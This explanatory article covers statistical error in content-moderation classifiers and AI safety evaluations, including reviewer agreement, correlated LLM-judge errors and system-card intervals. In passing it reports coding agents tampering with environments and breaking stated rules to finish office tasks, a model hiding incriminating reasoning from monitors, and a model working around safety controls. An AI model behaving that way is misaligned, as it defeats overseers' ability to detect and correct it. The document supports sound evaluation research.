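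### Perspective API's score

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of comments since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive someone out of the conversation. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) cites the service's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. This interpretation of the score is the panel view, with readers in general as the panel.

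The training labels fit that reading. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 raters judged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. With at most ten raters, the highest possible share below 1 is 0.9, so no label could have been 0.99.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that the score measures agreement among people. They cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, according to which Jigsaw normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. The score would then express the model's confidence on a platform where half the comments are toxic. They also found that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the raters' instructions let them apply the label for either reason. A score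 of 0.9 could therefore mean that nine in ten raters found a comment rude but unlikely to drive anyone away.

In an older test, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings, counting a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. Toxic comments didn't outnumber benign ones in any score band, even between 0.9 and 1. A lower cut-off would have given a better result, but the score of 0.83 for "holy shit, you are perfect!" would still have been wrong, because every rater found that comment not at all toxic.

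According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. After that, nobody will be able to score new comments with it, but researchers can still compare human ratings with its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which Hartmann and colleagues have published.

### How often reviewers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label. It is misleading when violations are rare, because two reviewers who allow nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

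κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and P_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each kept the same overall flag rate but assigned flags at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 items and disagree on 30, so their observed agreement (P_o) is 0.97. If each flags half the items, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.94. If each flags only 20 items, P_e is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.961, and kappa falls to 0.23.

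Some researchers consider this drop a flaw in kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, compared LLM judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for violations in reading files but −0.01 for tampering with the system environment. According to the paper, such tampering was so rare that a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, stays high in such cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, experts judged whether human reviewers' comments were correct. They agreed on 84.7 percent of the comments, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

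For anyone who has to rely on the flags, though, the low kappa is the more useful warning. In the example where each reviewer flagged 20 items, they had only 5 in common. Each would reject 15 of the other's 20 flags, yet AC1 would be 0.97.

Annotators agree much more in some recent studies of policy labels than in others. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two co-authors independently labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts and a third settled disagreements. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, had two of five annotators decide how an AI system should handle each request or answer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used three annotators per tweet and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had three of six annotators label each of 950 TikTok items.

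| Decision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bluesky posts: safe or unsafe, and type of harm | not given | 0.81 |
| Requests and answers: allow, warn, review or refuse | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| Tweets: hateful, offensive or neutral | not given | 0.50 |
| Tweets: adult content | above 97% | 0.71 |
| Tweets: scam | above 97% | 0.25 |
| TikTok: anti-immigrant content | not given | 0.22 to 0.70, depending on the pair |

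Even the best of these figures indicates substantial disagreement. If the Bluesky kappa refers to the choice between safe and unsafe, it implies that the two co-authors disagreed on about 8 percent of posts. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts that Majumdar and colleagues drew at random were violations, so ten disputed posts would be enough to change the measured prevalence by a third.

Majumdar and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, and judged only 83.7 percent of them unsafe. On the textual view, Bluesky mislabelled about one post in six, assuming the researchers read the policy correctly, while on the panel view two panels reached different decisions. Nobody outside the company can tell which description is right, because Bluesky's human moderators assign three of the nine labels in this sample and work from rules that the company doesn't publish.

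### How reviewers' mistakes change measured precision

Suppose all of a classifier's flags are true violations, but reviewers mislabel 2 percent of true violations as allowed. The classifier's measured precision will be 98 percent. Checking more flags only narrows the interval around 98 percent. The classifier would pass the 299-flag test, which allows no errors, about once in 400 attempts (0.98^299).

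In general,

measured precision = P × (1 − a) + (1 − P) × b

where P is the true precision, a is the share of flagged violations that reviewers label as allowed, and b is the share of flagged allowed items that they label as violations. An operator who knows a and b can solve for P, which amounts to a Rogan-Gladen correction with reviewers in the place of the judge. On the textual view, measuring a and b requires someone who applies the policy better than the reviewers do. On the panel view it is easier, because the operator can send a sample to the full panel and count how often a single reviewer departs from its decision.

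Reviewers' mistakes on allowed items distort measured sensitivity the most. In the first section's worked example, a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 violations among a million items. Suppose reviewers label all million items, miss 2 percent of the violations and wrongly mark 0.5 percent of the allowed items as violations. They will record 980 real violations and 4,995 false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier will have flagged 932 of these 5,975 items, so its measured sensitivity will be about 16 percent instead of 90 percent.

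Researchers sometimes test the effect of label errors by adding more of them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, flipped its judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The absolute rates could still be wrong, and the paper notes that the test can't rule out systematic bias.

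### When the labels share the classifier's mistakes

If an LLM supplies the labels, measured precision can be too high, especially when the LLM makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose 900 of a classifier's 1,000 flags are true violations, so its true precision is 90 percent, and the LLM labels all 900 correctly. If the LLM also labels 5 of the 100 false flags as violations, measured precision is 90.5 percent. If it mistakes jokes for threats, as the classifier did, and labels 80 of the false flags as violations, measured precision is 98 percent.

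Language models share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with reference answers. The judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

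Another possible explanation is that some reference answers are wrong. If 5 percent were wrong, and the judges were really right 97 percent of the time with independent errors, the judges would score about 92 percent and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59. Hossain and colleagues observed results close to these but do not claim to have identified the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, and says its data can't separate them.

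Shared mistakes are easier to establish when the correct answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade other models' answers to test questions and compared the grades with the graded models' true accuracy. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider.

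In content moderation, for example, researchers used scores from Perspective API to label training data, trained classifiers on those labels, and then evaluated the classifiers against Perspective. In an early test, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, a classifier that inherits such errors does well in this kind of evaluation because the standard contains the same errors.

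### Reviewers who see the verdict

Human labels can also repeat a classifier's mistakes if reviewers see its verdict first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations about health and local issues. Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw only the text. Other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. In some cases, these labels came with a note that they were from AI or were already highlighted in the form.

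Annotators adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against these labels, the models' measured performance rose. The annotators also felt more confident, but they did not work faster. On the health conversations, they averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for part of the difference.

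The size of the effect may differ between assigning themes and enforcing a policy, but even a moderate effect matters for a 99 percent claim. If a classifier's precision is 97 percent and reviewers accept two in three of its false flags because they have seen its verdicts, measured precision is 99 percent.

Hiding the score isn't enough, because reviewers working through a queue of flags know that the classifier flagged every item. An operator can hide the verdict too by mixing in unflagged items, but this takes more labels. With equal numbers of each, the 299-flag test takes 598 labels, though the unflagged items also help to find missed violations. This precaution matters as much under the panel view as under the textual view, because if the true label were whatever reviewers decide after seeing the verdict, a classifier could become more accurate just by being more persuasive.

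### Judging several policies at once

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that reason about whether an item breaks a given policy. The models read the policy at run time, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. If the text of a policy alone determined every label, a model that reasoned well should come close to perfect accuracy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3 percent for the larger model. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the reference labels for all of them. The smaller model scored 43.6 percent, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2 percent, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2 percent.

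A model can be fairly accurate on each policy and still score low on this measure. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it included, so the next table shows several possible numbers, assuming that errors on different policies are independent.

| Policies per item | Accuracy per policy that gives 46.3% overall | Overall accuracy with 99% per policy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 68% | 98% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
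| 10 | 93% | 90% |
| 20 | 96% | 82% |

Errors probably cluster on difficult items, in which case accuracy per policy would be lower than the middle column shows. Mistakes in the reference labels also accumulate across policies. If 2 percent of the labels were wrong for each of ten policies, a model that applied every policy perfectly would score only 82 percent. OpenAI reports no agreement figure for its reference labels, so we don't know what share of the errors the models made.

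OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. One reason could be that examples show how reviewers apply a policy where its text is unclear, which would support the panel view. The Bluesky study provides little evidence for this explanation. On random posts, Gemini 3.5's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples of earlier decisions. But that sample contained only 27 violations, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

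### Remedies and what they cost

Having several reviewers label each item can remove careless mistakes. If each reviewer independently mislabels 2 percent of violations, a majority of three mislabels only 0.12 percent. An operator can get the same result with fewer labels by calling in a third reviewer only when two disagree, which for violations happens about 4 percent of the time. Checking 299 flags then takes about 610 labels, compared with 299 with one reviewer per flag. But a majority vote won't correct the 2 percent if they are ambiguous items that most reviewers misjudge in the same way.

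Adding more LLM judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues calculate that ten judges based on open-weight models share so many errors that they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Adjudication gives each disputed item a single label. In a study by He and colleagues, a lead adjudicator and a separate model each proposed a label, and three annotators who had not worked on the item then voted on the anonymised proposals. Annotators had disagreed on about 4,000 of 27,819 items. With one human proposal and three votes each, those items would add about 16,000 human judgments to the original 56,000. The model's mistakes can also enter the labels, although people make the final choice. The final label doesn't show whether annotators disagreed, so an operator who wants to know has to keep their original labels.

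Another option is for scores to reflect how far people agree, as Hartmann and colleagues want, so that contested items are visible. By the calculation behind the 299-flag test, showing that at least 99 percent of readers would call a single message a violation takes 299 readers who all say so. For a group of messages that all score 0.99, one randomly chosen reader per message is enough to estimate the average level of agreement. But the average doesn't distinguish a group in which one reader in a hundred dissents on every message from a group in which all readers agree that one message in a hundred is harmless.

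An operator can also let reviewers answer "uncertain". *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) did this, and excluded items that most reviewers marked uncertain when it compared human labels with its reference labels. An operator who does the same gets a cleaner figure, but that figure leaves out the items reviewers found unclear, which a classifier in use also has to judge.

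None of these methods helps if the policy or the model changes without a record. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text prompts, with a later version of Perspective. The service rated 49 percent fewer prompts toxic. Each label and score therefore needs a note of the policy version and model version behind it. Keeping these notes takes little work, but comparing versions requires new labels. In the study that allowed "uncertain", five annotators labelled each item under three criteria without seeing any model's verdict, for a total of 15 judgments per item.

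## What published violation figures report and what they leave out

A published violation rate can be wrong because of the choice of test items, variation between runs of the model, mistakes by the classifier or its reviewers, or changes since the test. The interval published with a rate accounts only for the errors its formula includes, which are often just the first two.

### Where the usual interval comes from

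Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that AI developers tended to print the highest test score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger unseen set and publishing a standard error with every score:

standard error = √(Var(s) / n)

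Here s is the score on one question and n is the number of questions. The variance of s has two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average of σ²

where x is the model's average score on a question over many runs, and σ² is the variation between runs on that question. A developer can reduce the second part by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. Further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

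The standard error formula needs an adjustment when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups, compared with 0.44 without. Safety tests often have the same structure, with many variants of one harmful request.

The formula treats every score as correct. A harmless answer that a grader marks as a violation counts as one, and asking the question again won't help if the grader keeps making the same mistake. This matters little for a maths test with known answers, but much more for a test of whether an answer is harmful.

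### Developers' system cards

With each major model, developers publish a system card that describes how they tested it. In a 2025 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent (± 0.29) of requests that clearly broke the company's policies. That overall rate combines 98.45 percent (± 0.46) with standard thinking and 99.06 percent (± 0.36) with extended thinking.

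These margins match the simple sampling formula. If they are 95 percent margins, the formula implies about 2,800 responses in each mode, and if they are standard errors, about 720. Sampling error therefore accounts for the whole margin, which doesn't include grading errors. The overall margin equals √(0.46² + 0.36²) / 2, which treats the errors in the two modes as independent. If Anthropic used the same requests in both modes, the errors are probably correlated, and the overall margin could be as high as 0.41.

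A small grading error could shift the measured share of harmful responses by more than the published margin. The published share is 1.24 percent, with a range of 0.95 to 1.53 percent. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5 percent of harmless responses as harmful and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 0.74 percent, below that range.

The cards from autumn 2026 cover more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes refusal rates with 95 percent intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Other AI models wrote the prompts. OpenAI doesn't identify the grader or explain which errors the intervals cover in its description of this test.

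The prompts were also written to make earlier models fail, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse and warns that the results don't represent real traffic. The same caution may apply to a separate OpenAI comparison, in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large unless the set was very small, but choosing prompts that older models had failed on could explain part of it.

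As models improve, grading errors make up a larger share of the measured failures. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so successful attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. If the grader counted one failed attack in a thousand as successful, its errors would make up nearly half of that 0.21 percent.

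Errors also accumulate when a test allows repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly marks 0.5 percent of its safe answers as harmful. After 100 attempts, the model would have a 39 percent chance of failing.

Comparing two models can mislead even when the same monitor checks both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and caught 90 percent of Sol's violations but only 60 percent of Astra's, Astra would have committed only a quarter fewer violations than Sol despite receiving half as many flags.

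Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. This rate leaves out any cases the monitor missed. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

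A violation rate also depends on whether it is measured per completion or per job, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions during one job. If a job takes 100 completions and each violation occurs in a different job, a rate of 0.01 percent of completions means that 1 percent of jobs contain a violation.

Some system cards mention uncertainty only in words. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". To interpret this, readers need to know how large the margin is and whether it includes grading errors. They also need to know who or what graded the results because, as the previous section explained, judges tend to share the mistakes of related models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes that earlier model as "mostly evaluated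 by Claude".

Sampling intervals don't account for mistakes in running a test. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A dated change log records the correction, so readers can tell which version of a figure they have.

### An audited judge that the interval ignores

Research papers often give enough detail to work out what an interval omits. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write insecure cryptographic code, for example by putting a secret key in the program itself. They wrote 150 tasks, each in an insecure, a neutral and a secure wording, and collected five programs per prompt, or 2,250 per model. GPT-4o judged the programs. The share with at least one vulnerability ranged from 56.0 percent for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to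 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Manolov and colleagues computed intervals by resampling the programs 1,000 times. They describe this under the heading "Judge Uncertainty", but the resampling keeps the judge's verdicts fixed, so the intervals reflect only chance variation among the programs. Repeated passes and majority votes reduce only the judge's random errors.

Manolov and colleagues also compared the judge with expert labels on 210 programs. They report an accuracy of 85.65 percent, a precision of 86.92 percent and a recall of 85.32 percent. These figures fit a table of 209 programs, one fewer than the stated total:

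| | Experts: vulnerable | Experts: secure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: vulnerable | 93 | 14 |
| Judge: secure | 16 | 86 |

The judge's sensitivity would then be 93/109, or 85.3 percent, and its specificity 86 percent. Cohen's kappa for this table is 0.71. The paper gives 0.772, which may be a misprint.

With these error rates, the correction for judge errors described earlier raises GPT-5.1's vulnerability rate from 70.0 to 78.5 percent. The next table also shows the effect of grouping programs by task. Each task has 15 programs, and a model that makes a mistake in one may well repeat it in the others. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between programs for the same task, since the published results don't include one.

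| Assumptions for GPT-5.1 | Vulnerability rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge always right, programs independent | 70.0% | 68.0 to 72.0% |
| Judge always right, programs correlated | 70.0% | 64.6 to 75.4% |
| Judge errs as in the audit, programs independent | 78.5% | 70.5 to 86.6% |
| Judge errs as in the audit, programs correlated | 78.5% | 67.8 to 89.2% |

The last interval is more than five times as wide as the first. Sensitivity now contributes more uncertainty than specificity, because most of the programs are vulnerable.

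The correction doesn't work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the judge, GPT-4o, flagged 89.1 percent of its programs. With a sensitivity of 85.3 percent, the judge should flag only about 85.3 percent even if every program were vulnerable. The judge may be better at finding flaws in Sonnet's code than in the audited programs, or the audit may have underestimated the judge's sensitivity by chance.

Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's errors mainly affect the absolute rates, because the same judge assessed every model. That holds only if the judge is about equally accurate on all of them. Suppose its sensitivity is 80 percent on GPT-5.1's code and 90 percent on DeepSeek Coder's, with a specificity of 86 percent on both. Correcting for these errors would raise GPT-5.1's published rate from 70.0 to 85 percent and DeepSeek Coder's from 77.1 to 83 percent, reversing their order.

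The audit may not be able to rule this out. It covered 210 programs, which Manolov and colleagues give as 9.33 percent of the judged programs. That is correct for one model's 2,250 programs, but 210 is only 1.3 percent of the 15,750 programs from all seven models, so the audit may have covered only one model. Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could share errors with the GPT models it judges and suggest using several judges in future.

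### Detecting violations with code

Some tests avoid most judge errors by checking directly what an agent did. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill that lacked a required signature. A program checked the activity logs and the final state of the server to see whether the agent had changed the protected item. It did not use what the agent wrote about its own actions.

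The agents broke rules stated in an internal document in 32.2 percent of runs. The rate rose to 43.6 percent when the software told them to keep going until they finished and sent them back to work if they stopped early. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 64.9 to 89.7 percent, an increase of 24.7 percentage points with a 95 percent interval of 17.5 to 32.0.

Lee and colleagues computed such intervals by resampling the 97 scenarios instead of the individual runs, much as Caldwell and colleagues resampled whole tasks in ScopeBench. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, but the interval still reflects variation between runs because the observed results include it, as in Miller's formula. Repeated runs would narrow the interval and show how much of its width comes from the choice of scenarios.

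A program can still apply the wrong criterion, and will then make the same mistake in every run. But Lee and colleagues have published their criteria, so others can check them. The absence of a violation doesn't always mean an agent followed the rule. The model gpt-oss-20b often didn't use any of the work tools, so it avoided some violations only because it failed to do the task.

Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to find out how violations happened in a sample of 358 runs. The judge labelled 87 of 98 violations of document rules, or 89 percent, as cases where the agent had written down the rule before breaking it. When the judge labelled 21 of the runs a second time, its answers matched the first set 86 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the question. This repeat test shows that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't check whether the labels are correct.

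The violation rates apply only to situations where the task and the rule conflict, because Lee and colleagues built that conflict into every scenario that included a rule. If such conflicts arise in 1 percent of ordinary office tasks and agents break rules only then, a benchmark rate of 43.6 percent would mean violations in about 0.4 percent of all tasks.

### Platform reports and European law

Online platforms usually publish the prevalence of violations, the number of items they removed and the outcome of appeals. Prevalence is the hardest of these to interpret alone, because a platform can lower it by removing more of everything, including allowed content. A reader also needs the precision of the removals to know whether the platform has become better at finding violations.

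The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires most platforms above a certain size to report on their automated moderation at least once a year. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated systems. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

The Act doesn't define accuracy or require an interval. The operator of the classifier in the first section's worked example could comply by reporting 99 percent accuracy, even though only 8 percent of its flags were right. People whose posts the platform removed would learn more from that second figure, the precision.

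Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, but reversals are a poor measure of errors. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of which broke no rules. Users complain about one in five of those 2,000 and one in twenty of the other 8,000, which is 400 complaints about each group. If reviewers decide every complaint correctly, they restore only 400 of the 2,000 posts removed by mistake.

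The platform's true precision is 80 percent, which it could estimate only by checking a random sample of removals. Readers could infer a precision of 96 percent if the platform reported that it reversed 4 percent of its removals, or 50 percent if it reported that half of all complaints succeeded.

### Losing access after a "high confidence" violation

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can send a safety identifier, a code for each user, with every request. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company completely blocks an identifier after a "high confidence policy violation". At present, it may do this over suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry. OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and advises developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

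The documentation doesn't state what score counts as high confidence, how often the system is wrong or how a user can appeal. A developer therefore can't tell a blocked customer how likely it is that the block was a mistake.

Even a very low error rate per request can affect many people, because each request is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a system wrongly finds a high-confidence violation in one allowed request in a million. Someone who sends 20 allowed requests a day makes 7,300 in a year, and the chance of a wrongful block during that year is

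1 − (1 − 0.000001)^7,300 = 0.0073

or about 0.7 percent. Among 100,000 such users, about 730 would lose access. If another 100 users were really seeking dangerous information and the system caught them all, only about 12 percent of the blocked users would have broken the policy.

False alarms would mostly affect a few professions, because most people never ask about pathogens, while a vaccine researcher may ask about them all day. OpenAI has a special access programme for some life-science work, which may help these users if they join before the system blocks them.

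OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs further checks. This suits uncertain cases better, because a false alarm only makes the user wait. When scores are calibrated, the threshold for acting should rise with the harm a false alarm does, so an irreversible block needs a much higher threshold than a delay.

Anthropic is open about false positives but gives no rate for them in its summaries, so a user can learn which model is stricter but not how often it wrongly blocks a request. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless uses. They cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily accepted a wider safety margin while working to reduce false positives.

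### An example of a complete report

A useful report lets readers recalculate its figures and decide whether those figures apply to a new case. The invented report below is about a platform that automatically removes threats.

| Detail | What the platform reports |
|---|---|
| Policy | Threats policy, version 3.1, unchanged during the period |
| Classifier | Version 4.2, with a threshold of 0.97 chosen on separate items from August |
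| Population and dates | All 10,000,000 public English-language posts from 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Flags | 41,200 posts, all removed automatically |
| Sample of flags | 2,000, drawn at random from the whole month |
| Review | Two people per post, unaware of the classifier's verdict, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Result | 1,990 violations and 10 allowed posts |
| Precision | 99.5%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 99.1 to 99.8% |
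| Disagreements | 70 of the 2,000 flags, of which the third reviewer judged 62 to be violations |
| Repeated runs | On a second run, 3 of the 2,000 posts scored below the threshold |
| Sample of unflagged posts | 20,000, drawn at random and reviewed in the same way, with 4 violations |
| Estimated missed violations | About 2,000, with a 95% interval of 540 to 5,100 |
| Appeals | 3,100 received and 150 upheld |
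| Limits | The intervals cover sampling only, and the results don't apply to private messages, other languages or later months |

If readers accept the reviewers' decisions, the interval for precision supports a claim of at least 99 percent for September's flags. Excluding the 62 disputed violations from the 1,990 lowers the precision to 96.4 percent.

The sample of unflagged posts also provides an estimate of sensitivity. The classifier flagged about 41,000 violations and missed about 2,000, so its sensitivity was about 95 percent, with a range of 89 to 99 percent because the number of misses is uncertain. Violations made up about 0.43 percent of all posts.

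The appeal figures are consistent with these results. A precision of 99.5 percent implies about 206 wrongful removals, and the platform reversed 150 removals on appeal. If it had reversed 1,000, the figures would be inconsistent, because the interval for precision implies at most about 380 wrongful removals.
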